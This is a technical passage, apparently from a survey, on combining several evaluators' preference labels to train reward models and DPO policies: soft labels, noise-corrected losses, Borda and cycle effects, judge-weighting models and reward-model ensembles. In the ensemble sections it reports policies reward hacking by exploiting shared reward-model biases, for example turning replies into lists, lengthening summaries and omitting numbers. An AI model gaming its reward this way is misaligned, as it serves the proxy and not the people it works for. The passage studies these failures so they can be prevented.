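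Developers still have to decide which pairs people should label. *RLTHF* (2025) describes sending people the pairs that are hardest to label automatically and keeping machine labels for the rest. This saves effort, but if "hard" means that evaluators disagree, nobody will check the pairs that they all get wrong. People should therefore also label a random sample of the pairs on which the evaluators agree. At the 9.1% error rate of Kohli's unanimous judges, a sample of 200 should contain about 18 mistakes.

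## Fitting one pairwise preference model to several evaluators

A vote labels only the pairs that the evaluators have judged. To score new responses, developers can pool the judgements and train one preference model on them, which may be a reward model or, with DPO, the policy itself. They then don't need to run the whole panel throughout training, and the scores can be less noisy because the fitted model averages over thousands of similar pairs as well as over evaluators.

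### Soft labels

Suppose two of three evaluators prefer response A to response B. A majority vote records a plain win for A. A soft label records the share of votes, q = 2/3, and the training loss becomes the cross-entropy between that share and the model's prediction:

L = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q. That gives a score difference of

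d = log(q / (1 − q))

For two votes out of three, the score difference d settles at log 2 = 0.69. For a unanimous label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training widens the difference without limit unless something else limits it, such as early stopping or a penalty on large scores. Small panels are often unanimous by chance. A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns three votes to none into q = 4/5 and a difference of 1.39.

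Entering each of the three votes as its own hard-labelled pair has the same effect as using the soft label, because the average of the three pairs' losses is the formula above.

A vote share is not always the right target. If one response is definitely better and three independent evaluators are each right 90% of the time, a two-to-one vote for response A means A is better with probability 90%, not 67%. The share makes more sense when a pair is truly ambiguous. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes this case for classification tasks on which people legitimately disagree. On three data sets of images and text, models trained on the shares were at least as accurate as models trained on single labels, and their KL divergence from the annotators' answers was 32% lower on average.

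### Soft labels in DPO

In DPO, the gap d becomes the gap in the rewards that the policy implies:

h = β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)]

Putting h into the soft-label loss gives conservative DPO, or cDPO. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, propose a different loss, −log σ((2q − 1)h), which shrinks the gap h before applying the logistic function. The two losses differ in how strongly they push the policy towards A and in where that push stops.

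| Loss | Strength of the push towards A | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a majority label | 1 − σ(h) | never |
| cDPO | q − σ(h) | σ(h) = q |
| Geometric DPO | (2q − 1) · (1 − σ((2q − 1)h)) | never, unless q = 1/2 |

At the start of training, h is zero and the cDPO and geometric DPO gradients are the same size. After that, cDPO widens the gap between the two responses only until the model's preference probability matches the vote share, as does the summed loss that Tamboli and colleagues objected to. Geometric DPO keeps widening the gap, but more slowly than it would for a unanimous pair.

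Furuta and colleagues argue that stopping at the evaluators' stated preference is a mistake when the goal is to write good text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, cDPO matched the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy still most often chose a low-reward action that was common in the training data. DPO and geometric DPO moved towards the high-reward actions. Geometric DPO also did best in their language-model experiments, where PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels, especially when most labels were only moderately confident. But an accurate reward may also be too weak to shift the policy because β is too high, and pushing past the stated preference is risky if the evaluators share an error.

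### Losses corrected for label noise

Another approach assumes that each pair has a correct label and that a random fraction ε of labels are flipped. Write L_A for the ordinary loss with A as the chosen response and L_B for the loss with B chosen. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this loss for a pair labelled A:

L_robust = [(1 − ε)L_A − εL_B] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. If A really is better, the label is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the expected numerator is

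(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L_A − εL_B] + ε[(1 − ε)L_B − εL_A] = (1 − 2ε)L_A

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L_A, the loss on a clean label. Random flips pull vote shares towards a half, and this robust loss (rDPO) corrects for that by moving the target away from a half. The cDPO loss with q = 1 − ε looks similar, but it has a plus sign where rDPO has a minus, so it moves the target towards a half. With ε = 0.1, a two-thirds vote share becomes a target of 0.71 under rDPO and 0.63 under cDPO.

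With the correction, the loss at ε = 0.4 is 3L_A − 2L_B, so each wrong label does much more damage. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that at this ε, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² = 25 times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels.

Their experiments suggest that the benefits of rDPO's correction can outweigh its drawbacks. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. The correction also helped when they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning (0.94, against 0.78 without it).

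Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results from a later comparison in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on three preference data sets. The table shows average accuracy over five tests.

| Training method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| cDPO's loss | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
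| rDPO's loss | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Two models filtering each other's data | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

At 40%, neither corrected loss beat the ordinary one. The last row is Zhang, Jing and colleagues' own method, which trains two reward models side by side, each learning only from the pairs that the other fits well. This filter removes many random flips because they are hard to fit, but it would probably keep a bias that runs through the whole data set, since that is easy to fit.

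Both groups flipped labels at random, as these losses assume, but evaluators' errors usually depend on the response. If a panel always prefers the more confident of two answers, its error rate is 0% when that answer is better and 100% when it is worse, and no single value of ε corrects that.

### Averaging probabilities or scores

When evaluators return probabilities instead of votes, averaging them before or after converting them to score differences can change the result. Suppose two evaluators prefer A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The average probability is 0.55, which corresponds to a score difference of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Converting each probability first gives score differences of 2.20 and −1.39, and their average is 0.41, about twice as large.

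Soft-label training can fit one Bradley–Terry model to several judges' probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to averaging the probabilities and then fitting the model.

Averaging probabilities and averaging score differences can favour different responses. If three evaluators give A probabilities of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25 of being better than B, the average probability is 0.497, which slightly favours B, but the average score difference favours A by 0.80. Averaging scores gives a very confident evaluator a lot of influence, since going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to its score difference but 0.009 to its probability. That influence is appropriate if the confidence is justified. But training pushes the policy towards responses that some evaluator greatly overrates, and averaging probabilities limits the harm because one of J evaluators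 can move the average by at most 1/J.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

So far each pair has had its own best-fitting score gap. But a reward model must give each response a single score that it uses in comparisons with every other response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of the vote against all the others.

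The reason lies in the slope of the loss. Let p(a, b) be the share of judgements that prefer a to b. With equally many comparisons of every pair, the slope with respect to r(a) is zero when

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The left side grows with r(a), so a response has a higher score exactly when its total on the right is larger. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any response any score, conditions that real reward models meet only approximately.

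Borda counts can overrule a majority. If three evaluators measure brevity and rank three responses A, B, C, while two measure correctness and rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though most of the evaluators rank A first.

| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

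B gets the highest score, 0.31 above A, although 60% of the evaluators prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would lead B by 0.41. The trade-off between brevity and correctness therefore depends on which other responses are in the training set, rather than on anyone's deliberate choice.

Pooled comparisons, like votes, don't record how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants are well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention grants for poorer students. A chatbot trained on all the applicants' comparisons learns to leave the grants out, even if the few who need them lose far more than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average score from comparisons alone. If the evaluators all measure one quality, with independent noise that has the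 same distribution for every response, the fitted ranking is generally correct.

They tested the mixed case on a data set in which half the labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the more harmless one. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
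|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, then used the first percentile of that distribution. Such a model can also show when a data set mixes different qualities. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined.

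### Majority cycles

Sometimes no ranking fits the votes. Suppose three evaluators rank three responses as follows.

| Evaluator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three evaluators can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Matching these soft labels would require a score gap of 0.69 for each pair, but the three gaps, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), always add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.69. Each response wins half its votes overall, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. The problem is hard to see in the training loss, which is 0.69 per pair, compared with 0.64 for a model that reproduced the vote shares exactly.

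A tie is a sensible conclusion if the evaluators are all noisy measurements of one quality. But if they separately measure correctness, brevity and politeness, a tie hides large differences between the responses.

Comparing some pairs more often than others can replace the tie with a ranking. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the data include no comparisons between A and C, fitting the model to the same three evaluators gives A, B and C scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The model then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two of the three evaluators prefer C to A.

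A good fit doesn't prove that the reward model is good either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly when the chosen response to a prompt comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the first source's probability of writing it and the second's. If a developer took every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, the reward model would give higher scores to responses more typical of the strong model, including for habits unrelated to quality.

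### Models that can represent cycles

A model that reads two responses together and returns a probability can represent a preference cycle, because it doesn't have to score each response separately. But comparing every pair in a GRPO group of 64 responses takes 2,016 model calls, or 4,032 if each pair is checked in both orders.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, cut this to one call per response. Their model turns each response into a list of numbers, and a simple formula compares two lists. With two numbers per response, A's lead over B is

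s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The cycle appears when the three responses are arrows of length 0.89 pointing 120 degrees apart. A then leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 0.69. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise leads.

On four sets of cyclic preferences, this model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models were right 50% to 63% of the time. The test pairs were new, but they came from the same data set as the training pairs. On RewardBench, this model scored 7.4 points higher than Bradley–Terry at 2 billion parameters and 1.3 points higher at 8 billion.

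Training a policy still requires one number per response, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use each response's average lead over the others in its group. In a group with one each of A, B and C, all three averages are zero, so they again fail to show the cycle. If the policy starts to write mostly A, C gets the highest reward because it beats A. Once the policy writes mostly C, B gets the highest reward, and so on. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average of the policies from successive rounds approaches an equilibrium at which no alternative policy does better.

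They also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for three rounds and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. These are the results with their own training method. The length-controlled rate corrects for a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Preference model used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
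| General, 2 billion | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General, 8 billion | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The general model raised the plain win rate but lowered the length-controlled one, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Because the model can represent more kinds of preference, it can also represent more kinds of bias.

### A separate parameter for each judge

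Soft-label training counts all evaluators equally. Qian and colleagues relax this with BT-σ, which learns each judge's reliability along with the scores, much as Dawid–Skene does for votes. In BT-σ, judge k prefers response i to response j with probability

P_k(i beats j) = σ((s_i − s_j) / t_k)

where s_i is the score of response i and t_k belongs to the judge. (They write σ_k for t_k, hence the name.) A small t_k means that the judge's probabilities react sharply to differences in quality. If p_k(i, j) is the probability that the judge actually gave, the log-likelihood is

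Σ_k Σ_(i,j) [ p_k(i, j) log P_k(i beats j) + (1 − p_k(i, j)) log(1 − P_k(i beats j)) ]

Fitting the model requires no human labels. The first step is to average the judge's answers for each pair across the two presentation orders, which removes any preference for the first position. Every s and t starts at a random number between 0 and 1. A standard optimizer (L-BFGS-B) then adjusts them all together until the likelihood stops rising, usually within 100 steps.

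The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to s_i shows how the weighting works:

Σ_k (1/t_k) Σ_j [ p_k(i, j) − P_k(i beats j) ]

Each judge's disagreement with the current scores is weighted in proportion to 1/t_k, so a judge's weight increases with its decisiveness as well as its accuracy. Suppose two judges put every pair in the right order, but one gives 0.9 where the other gives 0.6. Their score differences are 2.20 and 0.41, so the second judge gets less than a fifth of the first judge's weight.

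Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on news summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. Both datasets include human ratings on four qualities. The table gives the average rank correlation with those ratings.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, hard labels | 0.473 | 0.573 |
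| Crowd-BT | 0.484 | not tested |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ, hard labels | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| BT-σ, soft labels | 0.505 | 0.598 |

The gains over soft labels alone are small, at 0.011 and 0.013. On SummEval, the best of the eight judges, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on its own, although a developer without human ratings wouldn't know to choose it.

The learned weights correlate more strongly with a judge's consistency than with its accuracy. On SummEval, 1/t_k had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the judge agreed with people and 0.90 with how well it avoided cycles. A biased judge can still be consistent. For example, one that always prefers the longer summary never produces a cycle. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges are consistent and share a bias, the bias can survive in the combined ranking.

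Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013 for crowdsourced labels, models unreliability differently. It assumes that annotator k reports an honest comparison with probability η_k and the reverse otherwise:

P_k(i beats j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i)

The two models predict different error rates when one response is clearly better. For a gap of 8 between two responses, a Crowd-BT annotator with η = 0.9 still errs 10% of the time, while a BT-σ judge with t = 2 errs less than 2% of the time. BT-σ suits judges that struggle only with close calls. But a judge that favors a stock phrase can also get an easy pair wrong, and it does so every time the phrase appears. Neither model accounts for this repeated error.

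Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use nearly the same formula as BT-σ, with a multiplier γ_k in place of 1/t_k and verdicts in place of probabilities. They make the scores add up to zero and fix the scale by making the γs multiply to one, since doubling every γ and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Their main addition is a proof that the estimates converge to the true values, which lets them calculate confidence intervals. In simulations with judges of unequal quality, 95% intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true score less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

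One test of the method ranked 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using ten language models as judges. The ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when weighting the judges equally. The method also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though GPT-4's score of 0.728 was almost equal to Claude-v1's 0.725. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the correlation with a reference ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference ranking came from applying the same method to all the data, which gives the method an advantage in this comparison.

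Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent given the scores and the γs, and they leave shared biases to future work. Neither they nor Qian and colleagues trained a policy on the combined scores. To do that, a developer could replace the separate scores s_i with a reward model's output r(x, y) and train the reward model together with the judges' parameters.

### Learning attributes and preferences together

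When evaluators measure different qualities, a model can keep their scores separate and still learn an overall preference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, do this with two outputs on one network. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of features, f. One output, w·f, is an overall score, and the other, Wf, predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The loss adds a Bradley–Terry term for preference pairs and a squared error for the ratings:

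L = −log σ(w·f(c) − w·f(d)) + ‖Wf(y) − ratings‖²

Here c and d are the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, and y is a rated response. The rated responses don't have to appear in any of the pairs, which helps because detailed ratings are scarce and preference pairs are plentiful.

Learning the overall score and learning the attribute scores each improved the other. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 preference pairs, the overall score's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.2% to 71.0%, while averaging three ordinary reward models gave 65.2%. The attribute scores gained more, rising from 66.0% to 79.9% accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on 20,000 rated responses matched ArmoRM, the reward model with prompt-dependent weights, which was trained on 585,000.

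Zhang, Liu and colleagues also optimized policies against these models and scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter gold model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose slowly during reinforcement learning and then fell while the training reward kept rising. With the joint model, the gold score rose throughout training, and it also kept rising in best-of-K selection with up to 405 draws. A harder test used prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. Training the two models separately and averaging their scores still worked in reinforcement learning. In best-of-K selection, however, it did worse than the ordinary reward model because the attribute model was weak. The joint model did best with both methods.

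Using the overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, probably because learning to predict attributes improves the shared features. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the average predicted attribute score, provided that preferences and attribute ratings are positively related in the data. The guarantee covers predicted ratings, so it doesn't protect against biases in the ratings used for training. The gold model was also trained on the data set that supplied the training pairs for the easier test, so it may share some of the joint model's errors.

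### Independent noise and shared bias

Fitting one model to many judgements removes independent noise well. Suppose evaluators would prefer A 90% of the time, but random errors reverse 20% of their votes. A then gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the votes, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A is still ahead, and the estimate becomes more stable with more data.

Suppose that every evaluator adds 0.5 to the score of a response that sounds confident. If two responses are equally good but only one sounds confident, that one gets σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of the votes, and the model learns a gap of 0.5. More pairs, or more evaluators with the same bias, make that estimate more precise. The reward model then adds the same bonus to every new response that sounds confident, without the noise that might have made the bonus harder for a policy to exploit.

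In an experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem and then learned from those whose answers matched a target. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points when the target was its own most common answer, 4.5 points when it was the consensus of other models, and 5.5 points when it was the answer key. The model's own answers helped less because sampling the same model again repeats its systematic errors, while the other models' errors evidently differed enough for much of the error to cancel.

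A single fitted score also erases the evaluators' disagreement. It gives a gap of zero both to a pair that every evaluator considers a tie and to a pair where half the evaluators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

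## Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

Developers can train several reward models instead of one, score every response with all of them, and lower the reward where the scores diverge. The models, together called an ensemble, are usually trained on the same preference data, so their scores are repeated measurements of one quality. If only some of the models rate a response highly, their high scores may be errors.

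### Three rules and a worked example

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores s₁, …, s_J of an ensemble:

mean: s̄ = (1/J) Σ s_j

minimum: min(s₁, …, s_J)

penalised mean: s̄ − λD, where D = (1/J) Σ (s_j − s̄)²

D is the variance of the members' scores for one response, and λ is the weight of the penalty for disagreement. Here four members score three responses, with λ = 0.5.

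| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.8, 0.6, 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.30 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| C | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

B has a higher mean score than A, but A has the higher minimum and the higher penalised mean. Choosing A is right if the first two members overrate B, and wrong if the other two underrate it. If C is a bad response that all four members overrate, it still ranks first under every rule, because a shared error produces no disagreement to penalise.

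*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* takes issue with how researchers present such rules. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes them as heuristics that come with little guidance on which to prefer or how to tune them, and instead derives one effective reward from a probability distribution over possible rewards. One of its two starting points is robust optimization. Imagine an opponent who can put more weight on the low scores, but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The standard solution to that problem is

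r = −τ log[(1/J) Σ exp(−s_j/τ)]

As τ grows, the opponent can change less and r approaches the mean, while as τ approaches zero, r approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, r equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2τ). With τ = 1, response A gets 2.00 and B gets 1.50. The three rules therefore apply the same kind of caution to different degrees, although someone still has to choose τ.

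### Caution when labels are randomly wrong

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with an ensemble of proxies instead of a single one. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In most experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to match the approximate rate at which human annotators disagree. They trained five proxies on the same labels, including the flipped ones. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the final layer and the order of the training data. Most proxies had 44 million parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

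In best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 draws, the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean all beat the average single reward model. They improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score peaked and then fell under the mean, but it did not fall under the other two rules.

The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives. The cautious rules alone reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 for drifting from the starting model eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to achieve the same stability, which held the policy back enough to lower its final score. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a penalty of 0.1. Training with a cautious rule therefore still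 requires a KL penalty, but a much smaller one than training with a single reward model.

The members' disagreement during training suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean evidently moved towards responses that some members overrated.

The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-K selection. This table gives the share of prompts on which each policy's response got a higher gold score than the response of a policy optimized against one member. In these runs, 25% of labels were flipped.

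| Size of each reward model | Optimization | Mean | Penalised mean, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-K | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-K | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-K | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-K selection, most of the gain comes from using an ensemble rather than a single member. In reinforcement learning, penalising disagreement adds 7 or 8 points to the win rate, although these win rates vary by 3 or 4 points depending on which single member they are measured against.

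Coste and colleagues got similar results with 35% of the labels flipped, and with 10,000 training steps instead of 3,000. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth member added little. They also found that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs didn't predict whether a policy would exploit it. The member with the worst loss did not lead to over-optimization, so a developer could not have picked the best member in advance by its loss.

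The gold score does not measure truth, as one set of sample answers shows. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly wrote that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the penalised mean repeated themselves less, but they put the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

### Errors that every member learns

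In this experiment the gold model defined quality, so any answer it scored highly counted as good. The proxies' errors came from random flips, limited data and small size, and separately trained models often differ in such errors. Human preference data can also lead every model in an ensemble to make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on three tasks. Two used human preference labels, one for summarising Reddit posts and the other for replying helpfully in a conversation. In the third, a model wrote news summaries and the reward measured whether the article supported them.

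Eisenstein and colleagues also varied how different the ensemble members were. In most ensembles, the members share one pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model read. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

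The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest ones were right on 71.4% of the Reddit pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed when one model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries. That model scored its choice 2.21 higher than a random summary, while models with the same pretraining scored it 1.96 higher and models with different pretraining 1.68 higher. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore share some of the errors that selection exploits, and they give each other's choices scores that are too high.

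Ensembles worked better when their members differed more. The next table shows how often a response selected from 64 summaries or 32 replies, using the largest reward models, beat one from the starting model. The evaluator was another T5 reward model, with 11 billion parameters.

| Rule | Reddit, fine-tuning seeds | Reddit, pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, fine-tuning seeds | Helpfulness, pretraining seeds |
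|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on Reddit and 77.9% on helpfulness. The plain mean scored highest in every column. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. At the smallest size, for instance, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate of the ensemble whose models had different pretraining from 72.1% to 73.1%.

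In reinforcement learning, an ensemble's benefit depended on how far the policy could drift. These are average scores from the large evaluator on the helpfulness task, for policies trained with the smallest reward models.

| Reward | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
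| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Using an ensemble made little difference when the KL penalty was strong. When the penalty was weak, the policy trained on a single reward model collapsed, and the policy trained on an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining more or less collapsed too. Giving the members different pretraining prevented most of the damage. Penalising disagreement helped the ensemble with shared pretraining a little at the weaker KL penalties, but hurt the ensemble with different pretraining at every setting.

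The large evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, to compare responses. Its comparisons also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but they revealed more reward hacking. On the news task, ensembles of either kind gave only small gains.

They then looked at what the policies wrote, and found five habits that the ensembles had failed to stop:

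- On the helpfulness task, about half of the replies became lists. Policies trained on three of the five members did this, and so did the policy trained on the ensemble.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- News summaries, by contrast, became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is harder to contradict.

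Human raters slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training exaggerated that preference far beyond anything in the data. Lists are harder to explain, because they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, so the labels show no obvious preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement is a reasonable guide to uncertainty near the data, but farther away it can be low because the members share the same error.

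### How the two experiments fit together

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles could practically eliminate over-optimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that they could not. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results. The researchers treat the ensemble's members as independent draws from all the reward models that a training procedure might produce, and define r̄ as the average of all those possible models. They prove that the expected gap in target quality between a policy trained on the mean of J members and a policy trained on r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√J.

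A large enough ensemble produces the ideal policy if r̄ equals the target quality, but if r̄ contains a bias, adding members brings the policy closer to the one that fully exploits it. Coste and colleagues' random flips mostly blurred the scores without favouring any kind of response, so r̄ stayed close to the gold model's ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble members all gave higher scores to length and lists, and adding more members would not have removed that bias. Pretraining members with different seeds helps because some errors that the whole ensemble would otherwise share then vary between members.

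The theorem describes the limit of many members better than it describes a real ensemble. The constant in front of 1/√J can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing for an ensemble of five. The theorem also doesn't cover the minimum score, which keeps falling as members are added, even if their errors average zero.

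Both experiments used models that are now small and old. The more recent audit by Afrin and Shihab supports their main findings but shows no clear advantage for the minimum or the penalised mean over the plain mean. A 2026 comparison of trained policies, described below, suggests the mean was the best of the three. Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement seems most useful when the members are small and noisy and the policy is free to drift.

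### Averaging the weights

Scoring every response with five reward models takes five times as much computation as using one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by combining several reward models into one. The models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints, and their parameters are then averaged.

It is surprising that this works, because a neural network is highly nonlinear, and the average of two good networks is usually useless. Fine-tuning, however, moves the parameters only a short way from their shared starting point. Write φ_j for the parameters of member j and φ̄ for their average. For small differences,

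r(φ_j) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · (φ_j − φ̄)

The differences φ_j − φ̄ add up to zero, so averaging both sides over the members removes the last term. The averaged model's score is then approximately the average of the members' scores. Ramé and colleagues checked this on summaries unlike the training data. The averaged model was at least as accurate as its members were on average, and about as accurate as an ensemble that averaged their scores. Networks trained from scratch don't have this property, even if they start with the same random values.

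When some labels are wrong, the approximation fails in a useful way. A reward model can fit a wrong label only by memorising some quirk of that example, and different training runs memorise different quirks. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that a feature each run learns to use with probability p gets a weight of p in a large ensemble of scores but p² in the merged model. The weight is squared because averaging scales the feature by p in both the layer that detects it and the layer that uses it.

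| Feature | Share of runs that learn it | Weight when averaging scores | Weight when averaging parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised quirk | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Useful signal | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
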